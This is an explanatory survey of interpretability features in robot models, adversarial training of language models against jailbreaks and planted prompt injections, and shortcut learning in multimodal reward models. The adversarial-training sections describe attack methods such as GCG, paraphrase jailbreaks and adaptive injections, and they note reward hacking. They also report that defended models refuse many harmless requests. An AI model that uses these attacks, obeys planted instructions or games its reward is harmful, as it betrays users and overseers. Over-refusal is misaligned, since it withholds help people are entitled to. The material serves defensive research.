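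Scaling a feature can also change how a robot performs a task without making it fail. Amplifying one feature in π0.5 by 50% made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, and all 30 trials succeeded. That feature came from the random sample, not the event ranking. In a separate experiment on new starting positions, amplifying an event-ranked feature made the robot lift the bowl only 0.9 centimetres higher.

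### Features with more than one dimension

An ordinary SAE feature has one direction and one strength, which suits a position or a joint angle poorly. If activations trace a helix as the arm moves, an SAE divides the curve among several features, each active on one stretch. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* instead gives each feature a small block of directions:

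$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g} z_g D_g$$

With blocks of three, $z_g$ is a list of three numbers and $D_g$ contains three directions. Only the blocks whose $z_g$ have the largest norms stay active. The norm measures how strongly the feature is present, and the position of $z_g$ in the block's three-dimensional space can show where on the helix the activation lies.

The researchers trained block dictionaries and ordinary SAEs on the same 52 million activations. They then told a robot to put one object in a basket and edited the features at the object's name to make it choose another. The robot completed the redirected task in 93.3% of 60 trials with block features, compared with 75.0% with ordinary SAE features. The block edits used slightly fewer features, 2.3 on average instead of 2.5, but each block feature contained three numbers. Ordinary SAEs did better when the researchers edited image tokens,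 reproducing 97.3% of the effect of activation patching in new episodes, compared with 84.6% for standard blocks.

They also used a block feature in π0.5 that was active when the robot recovered from a failed grasp to find training data. The researchers retrained the policy so that it didn't learn from the moments that activated this feature, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens. When they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp, the robot took 12.9 seconds on average to reopen it, up from 3.1. When they left out the same amount of random data instead, the robot took 4.3 seconds. The policy retrained without the recovery moments still succeeded in all 20 undisturbed trials.

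### Reading features without changing them

Failure detection avoids the reconstruction problem because the SAE only reads the activations, so its reconstruction errors don't affect the robot's actions. Ahmed and colleagues record which named features are active at each step, how long they have been active and how often they switch on and off. A linear model turns this record into a failure score, and the features that contribute most to the score help explain an alarm.

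This monitor reached an AUC of 0.991 on π0.5 in simulation, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that used the full activations. It raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, compared with 6%, and its alarms came a median of 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25. On OpenVLA, it read layer 20 and scored between 0.89 and 1.00 on three sets of tasks, about as well as the full activations. Jin and colleagues had found that inserting a reconstruction at layers 16 or 24 of OpenVLA almost entirely stopped the robot from working.

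Results on a physical robot were much weaker. The main monitor scored 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another. With so few attempts, these scores are too close to chance to count as clear success. The researchers note that an operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, which left little to detect. Explaining failures was also harder than detecting them. On OpenVLA in simulation, the written diagnosis was right about the type of failure in 15 of 48 cases.

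## Does adversarial training on continuous perturbations protect models that read text?

Training language models on slightly altered word embeddings makes them harder to attack, even though an attacker who types text can't produce such embeddings. The training protects better against odd strings of tokens than against reworded requests, and recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it helps against planted instructions.

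Adversarial training changes a model instead of explaining it. The attacker may be a person or an automated search. One can even regard reward hacking as an attack in which the model being trained exploits the reward model that scores it.

### The ball around a photograph

For images, researchers usually write adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

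The inner part searches for the change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that most increases the loss $L$. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the correct label $y$ despite this change. The changed image must stay inside a norm ball, the set of all points within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. If distance means the largest change to any pixel value, a ball of radius 8 contains every version of the image in which no pixel value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

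An attacker could send nearly any picture in the ball of small perturbations around an image, and people would still give it the original label. Gradient search works just as well on word embeddings, but the points it finds don't correspond to any text.

Suppose the embedding of "good" is at 0 on a line and the nearest other word, "fine", is at 1. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.3 teaches the model to answer correctly everywhere from −0.3 to 0.3. The only word in that interval is "good" itself, so the training doesn't cover any word swaps. A model that is right throughout the interval and wrong at 1 gets a perfect training score. Real networks may change more smoothly than that, which would extend some robustness beyond the interval, but the training objective doesn't require this.

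A larger ball of perturbations around the embedding of "good" would include "fine", but it might also include "bad". *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) reports that "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in a network pretrained to predict text, because the two words fit into the same sentences. A review classifier that ignored a swap of "good" for "bad" would misclassify reviews.

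The number of swapped words is a poor measure of size too. *PerturbScore* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of swapping five words in a news item about a battery recall. Swaps chosen by an attack program moved BERT from 100% confidence in "science and technology" to 81% confidence in "business", while random swaps only lowered its confidence in the right answer to 90%. The paper therefore measures each edit by the size of the smallest change to the embeddings that disturbs the output as much as the edit does. This measures the damage an edit does, but the edit itself may move the embeddings much further.

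### A method for accuracy, not defence

Miyato and colleagues knew of no earlier use of adversarial training to improve a text model. They trained an LSTM to classify texts such as film reviews, and moved all the embeddings $s$ of a text together by

$$r = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y\mid s)$$

One gradient calculation therefore approximates the worst change. They normalised the embeddings first, because the network could otherwise have made perturbations of any fixed size $\epsilon$ harmless by learning very long embeddings.

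Adversarial training reduced the error rate on IMDB reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. The best result came from a variant that needs no labels, because it only penalises the model when a perturbation changes its prediction. Random noise did worse than every adversarial version, because in a space with so many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient and barely affects the loss.

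Miyato and colleagues propose adversarial training on word embeddings "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier" (helping it generalise), not as a defence. They point out that a perturbed embedding matches no word and that an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer.

Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, tried to bring the perturbations closer to language. Their method changes only some of the words and moves each of those towards a single neighbouring word. The results were almost as natural as the original reviews when measured by a language model's perplexity, which averaged 119.0 for their method, 117.9 for the originals and 122.5 for Miyato and colleagues' method. However, an embedding can move towards a word without reaching it, so most of the training points still match no text.

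### Turning it into a defence

Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) used perturbed embeddings to defend chat models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. Their method is called continuous adversarial training (CAT). Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write its objective as

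$$\min_\theta\ -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\right]$$

Here $E(x)$ is the list of embeddings of a harmful request, $y$ is a harmful answer and $\tilde y$ is a safe one. The perturbation $\delta^*$ makes the harmful answer as likely as possible while moving each token's embedding by at most $\epsilon$. The second term, computed on ordinary questions $x'$ and answers $y'$, keeps the model useful.

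CAT needs little compute because the gradient shows how to change every coordinate of every embedding at once. Following the gradient rarely leads to a real token, so a search over tokens has to run the model on many candidate texts. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, against attacks made of real tokens took 128 GPU-hours and cost about $192, while CAT took about 13 GPU-hours on the same kind of chip and cost $20.

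Adversarial training on continuous perturbations does protect models against attacks that use real tokens. Fu and Wang trained six models with a perturbation radius of 0.05 and tested them with GCG, an automated attack that uses the model's weights to choose its tokens. GCG's success rate fell from 84.6% to 12.6% on Vicuna-7B and from 74.6% to 7.4% on Mistral-7B. The training also made the models' answers much worse, especially Mistral's. A judge preferred Mistral's answers to those of an older reference model 91% of the time before the training and 16% after.

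On one CAT-trained version of Zephyr, Dékány and colleagues found that GCG succeeded 5% of the time and an attack that paraphrases the request succeeded 40% of the time. A paraphrase replaces many words and often changes the length of the text, so it probably lies far outside a small ball around the original.

### Moving the ball to a paraphrase

MixAT, the method that Dékány and colleagues propose, starts from both kinds of change. It takes a paraphrase $x'$ from a set $R(x)$ of rewordings of the request and then searches a ball around the paraphrase's embeddings:

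$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

By default, half of the training batches use paraphrases and the other half use balls around the original request. The researchers tested each model with 40 harmful requests, asked directly and through six kinds of attack. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked:

| Model | No defence | CAT | Paraphrases only | MixAT |
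|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

Training on continuous perturbations or paraphrases alone leaves most requests open to at least one attack, but combining them protects most of those requests. Where the ball of perturbations is centered may also matter. When the researchers alternated between plain paraphrases and balls around the original request, 22.5% of requests remained open to some attack for Zephyr and 37.5% for Llama 3. But with only 40 requests, the difference is three requests for one model and five for the other.

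MixAT's models also refuse many harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Llama 3 complied with 98% before MixAT training and 40% after. CAT reduced compliance to 48%. Some of the robustness therefore comes from refusing anything that looks suspicious.

Part of what CAT misses has nothing to do with the shape of the ball. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a few very successful attacks can get lost among many failed ones. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average with an expression built around

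$$\tau\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{L/\tau}\big]$$

For two examples with losses of 1 and 5, the average is 3, but with $\tau = 1$ this expression gives about 4.3, so the harder example dominates. The perturbations stayed the same. On Mistral-7B, the average success rate across four kinds of attack fell from 10.0% to 5.6% for CAT, and from 44.1% to 20.6% for a related method that trains on preferences. On Llama 3 8B, one version stopped every attack but answered only 65% of simple harmless questions.

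### Does it stop planted instructions?

In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but someone else has planted an instruction in a web page or email that the model reads. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried adversarial training on continuous perturbations against this threat and gave it up. They started from Meta-SecAlign, an existing defence that trains a model on texts with planted instructions. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one.

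In the continuous version, they added ten adjustable vectors to each planted instruction. They optimised these vectors for five or ten steps to make Llama 3.1 8B obey the instruction, then trained the model to ignore it. Afterwards, they measured how often planted instructions worked on SEP, a test with 9,160 examples:

| Position of the added vectors | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random gaps in the instruction | 7.0% | 4.4% |
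| Between sentences | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| End of the instruction | 4.4% | 2.2% |

None of the six versions improved on the 1.8% from training on plain text without the vectors. Some also damaged the model. With ten steps and vectors between sentences, the model scored 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 46.7% after text-only training.

The loss of ability is real, but the attack figures are weak evidence about adversarial training, which is meant to resist attacks that adapt to the defence. The planted instructions in this test are fixed in advance. Adaptive attacks succeed against the 1.8% model on 85–95% of examples.

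The fixed test also does not detect the benefit of adversarial training on real text. When Chen and colleagues used DPO on injections that a search had optimised against the model, the fixed-test figure rose slightly, to 2.3%, but the success rate of adaptive attacks fell to 24–32%. They report no adaptive tests of the six continuous versions, so these may have a similar undetected benefit or none.

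Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, got a much better result from continuous adversarial training. An overlay is a set of small networks that edit the residual stream of a frozen model, here Qwen3.5-9B, at chosen positions. The surrounding software marks untrusted text, and the overlay makes the model read any instruction there without carrying it out. GCG broke this defence on 36 of 50 items before adversarial training and on 7 after 300 steps of it. Several of those 7 were odd cases, such as one where the model printed the attacker's marker and then did the user's task as usual.

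Penman first tried training on stored GCG attacks. The overlay learned to block those attacks, but new ones still worked, and the attack success rate never fell below 28%.

### A ball that contains other words

Penman let each embedding in the planted instruction move by up to twice the average embedding length. Neighbouring tokens are about 1.15 average lengths apart, so the ball reaches well past the nearest word, unlike the one in the example with "good" and "fine". It should also contain every other word, except perhaps some with unusually long embeddings, because two vectors of average length are at most twice that length apart.

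An injection defence can use such a ball because the right answer doesn't depend on what the planted instruction says, whereas a review classifier would learn that "good" and "bad" are interchangeable. The right answer does depend on the rest of the passage, so Penman let those embeddings move by only 0.05 times the average embedding length and required each one to stay closest to its own token.

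The experiments also differ in how hard the training adversary works and what the researchers tested afterwards:

| | Vectors that move | Limit on the movement | Attacks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Ten vectors added to the planted instruction | 5 or 10 steps, no stated radius | Fixed texts |
| Penman | Every token of the planted instruction and up to 50 filler tokens | Twice the average embedding length, up to 600 steps | GCG, run afresh against each defence |
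| Dékány and colleagues | The whole harmful request or a paraphrase of it | A norm ball | Direct requests and six kinds of jailbreak |

The two results on planted instructions are therefore compatible. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, going from five to ten steps lowered the attack success rate at every position, which suggests that their training adversary was weak. But nobody has varied only the radius, so Penman's large radius is only a plausible explanation for the better result.

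Penman's training made the model worse at copying random tokens, which fits this explanation. The model copied 92.7% of random token strings exactly from the marked text before the training and 28.0% afterwards, although it still copied ordinary passages almost perfectly. A model that learns to give the same answer wherever an embedding moves within such a large ball may well lose information about exactly which token was there.

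The overlay also remains weak against some attacks on text. Penman used an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning to test an earlier overlay that had the same hardening. Automated judges counted 83.6% of 1,024 SEP items as broken. After reading these cases, Penman concluded that the model had followed a planted instruction or accepted a planted false premise in 31.4% of all items. The overlay's training doesn't address false premises.

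### What training on real text achieved

The same kind of attacker succeeded less often against Chen and colleagues' final models than against Penman's, on 7.0% of items with Llama 3.1 8B and 1.8% with Qwen3.6-27B. The comparison is rough because the base models and judging rules differ. Chen and colleagues trained on text injections that a search had improved over as many as 240 attempts. Training took 18 hours on 16 GPUs for the Llama model, and they then reused the same injections to train the Qwen model.

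Some of the gain came from a change to the loss. DPO and the new version, SecPO, both have the form

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x_{\text{ref}})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the undefended original, $y_w$ is the answer to the user and $y_l$ is the answer to the attacker. In DPO, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the text with the planted instruction. This ties the new model to the behaviour of one that obeys such instructions. In SecPO, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same text without the instruction, and the original model's behaviour there is what a perfectly secure model would copy.

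With search-based training, the new loss reduced the success rates of three adaptive attacks on Llama from 24–32% to 7–12%. GCG, an attack that produces unreadable token strings and was never used in the training, succeeded 5.8% of the time. So the protection from training on readable text can also extend to an attack that uses unreadable text.

### When does robustness in embedding space reach the input?

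Fu and Wang propose a theory of why CAT works using a much simpler problem. A transformer with linear attention receives $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ in its prompt, with $y_i = w\cdot x_i$ for some hidden $w$, and must predict $y$ for a new $x$. An embedding matrix $W$ first maps each $x_i$ to $Wx_i$. The training adversary perturbs each $Wx_i$ by up to $\epsilon$, while the test adversary perturbs the last $M$ inputs $x_i$ themselves by up to $\rho$.

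These two adversaries are related through the singular values of $W$, which measure how much the matrix stretches space in different directions. If the largest is $\sigma_{\max}$, then

$$\lVert W\delta\rVert \le \sigma_{\max}\lVert\delta\rVert$$

so a ball of radius $\epsilon$ among the embeddings covers every input change of size up to $\epsilon/\sigma_{\max}$. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\sigma_{\max} = 2$, it covers all changes up to 0.5. Fu and Wang prove a more detailed result, that the error under attack is at most of the order of

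$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}$$

plus a constant. For given singular values $\sigma_i$, a larger training radius lowers this limit.

The theorem doesn't address the main difficulty with text, which is that a word swap is never a small change. Its inputs are vectors of real numbers, so every point near a valid input is also valid. If each word is instead a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, any swap has length $\sqrt2$, and the embedding ball must be large enough to contain the new word. The theorem also assumes linear attention and analyses a stand-in for the real training objective. It supports using larger balls but doesn't explain why a radius of 0.05 helps against GCG.

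Fu and Wang also used the theory to derive a penalty on differences between the singular values of the embedding matrix. With the penalty, Vicuna's answers beat the reference model's 65% of the time, up from 37% with ordinary CAT, but every attack also succeeded slightly more often. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate fell from 46% to 30%. The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the new runs also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of its former weight, which alone could make a model more useful and less robust. Changing the strength of the penalty had little effect.

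### Guarantees need deletion instead of noise

Adversarial training only makes a model resist the attacks that researchers find, whereas randomised smoothing guarantees that no attack below a certain size will work. For an image, the classifier labels many copies with added Gaussian noise, and the most common label is the output. If that label has probability $p$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then no change to the image shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the output, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $p = 0.95$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, this radius is about 0.41.

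Continuous noise can be added to a word's embedding, but not to the word itself. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptDel* that the guarantees from adding noise to embeddings typically don't cover even one edit to the text. Inserting a word also shifts every word after it, so the embeddings of the original and edited texts no longer line up.

Their method deletes words at random instead. Suppose it deletes each word with probability $\psi$, and an attacker has replaced $r$ words. With probability $\psi^r$, all the replaced words disappear, and what remains looks exactly like a shortened copy of the original. If $p$ is the original vote for a class, the vote after the attack is therefore at least

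$$p - (1-\psi^r)$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $\psi = 0.9$, this is 0.54 for five replaced words and 0.48 for six, so the class keeps its majority after any five replacements, whatever the new words are. Deleting words can also reduce texts of different lengths to the same shorter text, so a more general version of the argument covers insertions and deletions. In practice, the method estimates $p$ from a sample of shortened texts, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

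The drawback is that the classifier has only about a tenth of the words to work with. A long review may still contain enough to classify, but a sentence of 20 words shrinks to about two. Huang and colleagues therefore let the deletion rate depend on the length of the text, and they report that the median number of texts covered by a guarantee grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of that size corresponds to only roughly five extra word replacements, because a text of 200 words with a vocabulary of 30,000 has about six million versions with one word replaced, and each further replacement multiplies the number by a million or more.

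These guarantees apply to classifiers, not to models that write free text, and a paraphrase easily exceeds five edits. Edit distance also doesn't measure changes in meaning. If a guarantee covers one insertion, the classifier will give a review the same label after someone adds "not" to it, even if the label ought to change.

### Discrete training for images, and images as a way in

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, did the reverse and made images more like text. They noticed that adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs but can raise it on text, so they turned photographs into codes from a finite vocabulary, as some current models do, and trained on adversarial changes to these discrete versions. They report better image classification and object detection. As with Miyato and colleagues' reviews,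 better performance on ordinary data doesn't show that a model can resist attacks. The codes are isolated points, and an attacker who can set every pixel can create images that fall between them.

An attacker who supplies an image to a VLM can make continuous changes to the vectors the language model receives, because visual tokens, unlike text tokens, don't have to match any word. The vision encoder and projector limit which vectors the attacker can produce, but Miyato and colleagues' assumption that attackers can't access the embedding layer no longer holds.

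Defences trained only on text may or may not cover such vectors. Chen and colleagues report that their model also resisted adaptive injections delivered through images, although they hadn't trained it for this. But if an image contains the instruction as legible writing, the model may handle it much like text, so resisting it wouldn't prove resistance to subtle changes in the pixels. Penman's ball is large enough to contain vectors that match no word, but those vectors can be at most about three times as long as an average word embedding, so the training wouldn't have covered any visual token longer than that.

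## Do multimodal reward models look at the image?

A reward model for a VLM takes an image, a question and an answer, and returns a score that should be higher for answers people prefer. The right score for "the car is yellow" depends on the image, but the usual training method doesn't force the model to use the image. Reward models trained on three common datasets judged new examples from the same dataset almost as accurately without the images as with them. Newer and larger models do use the image, but their judgments often stay the same when the relevant detail changes.

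### A loss that text alone can minimise

Researchers train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that the better answer $a_w$ beats the worse one $a_l$. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(q,a_w)-r(q,a_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

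Here $r$ is the score and $q$ is the question. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. In a multimodal reward model, the image $v$ becomes another input:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(v,q,a_w)-r(v,q,a_l)\big)$$

The model scores both answers with the same image, so any part of the score that depends only on the image cancels out of the loss. Using the image can lower the loss only if the score reflects how well each answer fits the image.

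Wording can lower the loss without the image. Suppose exactly one answer in each pair contains a certain cue, such as a stock phrase, and that answer is the better one in 95% of pairs. A score that adds $c$ to every answer with the cue and ignores everything else has an average loss of

$$-0.95\log\sigma(c)-0.05\log\sigma(-c)$$

The loss is lowest at $c \approx 2.94$, where it equals 0.199. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so the cue removes 71% of it, and perfect use of the image could remove only the remaining 0.199. If the cue were right in every pair, increasing $c$ would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero without any contribution from the image.

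The assumption that a reward model's score reflects all the information behind its training labels can fail. Annotators looked at the image when they chose between answers, but a model trained on their choices may not use it, because the loss depends only on which answer scores higher, whatever the reason. Text-only reward models have the same problem, since they can lower their loss by favouring a style of answer and ignoring the question.

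### Accuracy on and off the training data

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested how much this matters. They turned the VLM InternVL2-8B into a reward model by replacing its word-predicting layer with one that outputs a single score. They trained a separate version on each of three preference datasets. GPT-4V supplied the labels for VLFeedback, the makers of POVID inserted errors into good answers, and people corrected model answers for RLHF-V. Each version then judged held-out pairs from all three:

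| Training data | Accuracy on VLFeedback | Accuracy on POVID | Accuracy on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Average accuracy is 91.4% when the training and test pairs come from the same dataset and 68.1% when they come from different ones. The model trained on POVID is perfect on POVID test pairs but slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V.

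When the researchers removed the images from both training and testing, average accuracy within a dataset fell by only 1.2 points. This shows that wording is enough to predict the labels, but a model trained with images might still have used them. Removing the images only at test time checks this more directly, and it lowered accuracy by 2.8 points.

Li, Wen and colleagues define shortcut-failure degradation to measure reliance on wording in unfamiliar data. They train a text-only version of the reward model from the same starting weights and on the same pairs, but without the images. They then split a new test set into pairs the text-only model judges correctly and pairs it gets wrong. The degradation is the multimodal model's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. It averaged 39.5 points over the six combinations and ranged from 14.2 to 57.5.

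A model that never relied on wording would score near zero if the two groups were equally hard. But a pair with a doubtful label can make both models fail, so the groups may differ in difficulty, and part of the 39.5 points may have nothing to do with images. Still, the other explanations the researchers tested accounted for little. Cutting VLFeedback from 79,000 instructions to 3,000 lowered accuracy on the other two datasets only from 79.3% to 78.8%. Letting the model divide each image into 12 pieces instead of 6 barely reduced the degradation.

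### More weight for pairs that wording can't settle

Their repair trains the text-only twin alongside the multimodal model and multiplies the multimodal loss $L$ on each pair by

$$\frac{L_t}{L+L_t}$$

where $L_t$ is the twin's loss on that pair. If the twin's loss is 2 and the multimodal model's is 0.3, the weight is 0.87. If the twin's loss is only 0.1, the weight is 0.25. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the wording misleads or doesn't help. A mislabelled pair that neither model can fit gets a weight of about one half, so the method doesn't especially favour bad labels. After training, the researchers discard the twin.

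Reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar ones from 91.4% to 90.2%, which halved the gap between them. Some remaining gap is to be expected if the datasets also differ in what their annotators preferred. Versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data.

### Preference training without a reward model

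DPO, the preference-training method used in some defences against planted instructions, needs no separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss to an implicit reward $r(m,q,y)$. This reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer $y$ has become during training, given the image $m$ and the question $q$. The model can therefore also lower this loss by using the wording of the answers.

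In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, which tests whether answers invent things that aren't in the picture. This result comes from one small model, and ordinary DPO had improved its score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little improvement that the images could have accounted for.

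Their remedy adds pairs in which only the image differs. The preferred image $m_w$ is the original and the rejected one $m_l$ is a random crop of less than 20% of it. The new term is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(m_w,q,y_w)-r(m_l,q,y_w)\big)$$

The question and answer are identical on both sides of the comparison, so a reward that depends only on them cancels out and leaves the loss at 0.693. An anchor term also penalises the model if the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was before training. Ordinary DPO allows this as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls even more.

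| Model and training | MMHalBench score (0–6) | Share of answers with invented content | Object HalBench: descriptions with invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B, DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| Bunny 3B, MDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% |

Some of the improvement may come from Bunny saying less, since the share of a picture's objects it mentioned fell from 74.1% to 67.4% on another benchmark. The new term also doesn't ensure that the reward depends on whether the answer matches the picture. In principle, a reward could satisfy both kinds of pair by adding a score for wording to a score for how complete the picture looks.

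*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) suggests that the effect of removing images during reinforcement learning depends on the task. Training with blank grey images recovered much of the usual gain on a set of geometry problems but essentially none on a task that can't be solved without the image. The model also didn't learn to read the answer from the image when the image was present but a caption gave the answer away, even though it earned nearly full reward in training.

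### Do text-only preferences help?

One reply is that learning from text can't be so harmful, because multimodal reward models improve when they train on preference data with no images at all. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, trained the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a reward model on one dataset at a time. The table compares results on Multimodal RewardBench, a broad test, with results on the hallucination questions in VL-RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%:

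| Training data | Includes images | Multimodal RewardBench | Hallucination questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | yes | 65.3% | 92.4% |
| MMPR | yes | 69.8% | 95.5% |
| Olmo-2 | no | 71.4% | 57.6% |
| Tulu-3 | no | 70.1% | 60.4% |
| Ultra-Hard | no | 68.5% | 62.6% |

Reward models trained on the text datasets match or beat those trained on the multimodal ones on the broad test. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of mathematics and safety material in the text datasets. A model can often judge such answers from the text alone, so training on text helps, but it doesn't teach the model to check an answer against a picture. On the hallucination questions, where that check matters most, the text-trained models do only a little better than guessing.

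*MSRL* (2026) supports the more modest version of the reply. It trains a judge on text first and on images last, and attributes most of the judge's ability to reason about rewards to the earlier stages. Training on as few as 5,000 multimodal examples then improved the judge substantially further.

The scores above 90% also call for caution, because a model can score well using the wording alone on pairs that resemble its training pairs, as happened with POVID.

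### Is this length bias again?

Text-only reward models have long been known to favour longer answers, and length, a cue in the text itself, also explains part of the multimodal problem. The better answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs but 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A model that learned from POVID to prefer short answers would tend to choose wrongly on RLHF-V, which may partly explain the score of 47.8%. But when Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the test sets for length, their text-only models lost only a little accuracy, so other cues remained. In POVID, for example, inserting an error often adds a detail that the question didn't ask for. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried dividing each score by the logarithm of the answer's length and saw no improvement.

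*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) separates length from informativeness, which is how much explanation and detail an answer gives beyond a minimal reply. The study tested VLMs prompted to choose the better of two answers. GPT-4o chose correctly in 85.3% of cases when the more informative answer was better and in 26.3% when it was worse, a gap of 59.0 points. The same comparison for length gave a gap of 32.9 points. Using only pairs of similar length reduced the informativeness gap to 44.6 points.

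Text reward models' tendency to prefer an answer because it sounds good therefore carries over to images. These results don't show whether images make it worse. A matching test in text would remove the question from the model's input and measure how far accuracy falls.

### Do stronger judges use the picture?

Zou and colleagues also repeated the image-removal test on much larger models. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 65.5% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 57.9% on another. Across six models, including the image changed accuracy by between −1 and 4 points. Most of these judges were prompted, not trained as reward models, so the Bradley–Terry loss can't be the whole explanation. In some examples, the same model answered the question correctly when asked directly, then chose the wrong answer as a judge. When each judge first corrected both answers against the image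 and then compared them with the corrected text, GPT-4o's accuracy on the first benchmark rose to 75.8%.

If adding the image corrects ten verdicts and makes ten others wrong, a judge's accuracy doesn't change, even though it used the image. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, therefore tracked individual verdicts. They gave nine judges a piece of reasoning with one false claim about a picture, such as the height of a bar in a chart, and then edited the picture to make the claim true. Their grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after this edit, minus the share that change after a harmless re-encoding. They also measured how often each judge scored the correct reasoning above the false version on the original picture. A judge that ignored the image would score 0 on the first measure and at most about 0.5 on the second.

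GPT-4o scored 0.43 and 0.65. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the newest model in the study, scored 0.70 and 0.87, so it was using the image. But on the two larger datasets, the typical judge responded to only about half of the edits to details it could otherwise read.

A model can also get a low grounding score even when it responds to the image. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision identified the false claim every time when shown the original picture, but its verdict never changed after the edit. Its scores did change, but not enough to cross the cut-off between verdicts.

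How much a judge depends on the image also varies with the benchmark. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) gave an untrained Qwen3-VL-30B judge blank or mismatched images on parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2, and its accuracy fell almost to chance. The answers in that benchmark can themselves be images, so a judge can rely less on wording to choose between them.

### Which pairs require the image?

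Suppose we have two pictures and two answers, each right for a different picture. A reward model that scores only the wording gives the same answer the higher score both times, so it must get one comparison wrong. Adding a separate score for the picture doesn't help, because it changes both answers' totals by the same amount. Only a model that compares the answer with the picture can get both right.

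Most preference data lacks this balance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *DT2IT-MRM* that preferred answers often come from stronger models, so a reward model can learn to recognise those models' style. Where possible, they draw both answers in a pair from the same model. Their reward model averaged 80.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 75.2% for BaseReward, though it also had a newer base model and other changes to its data.

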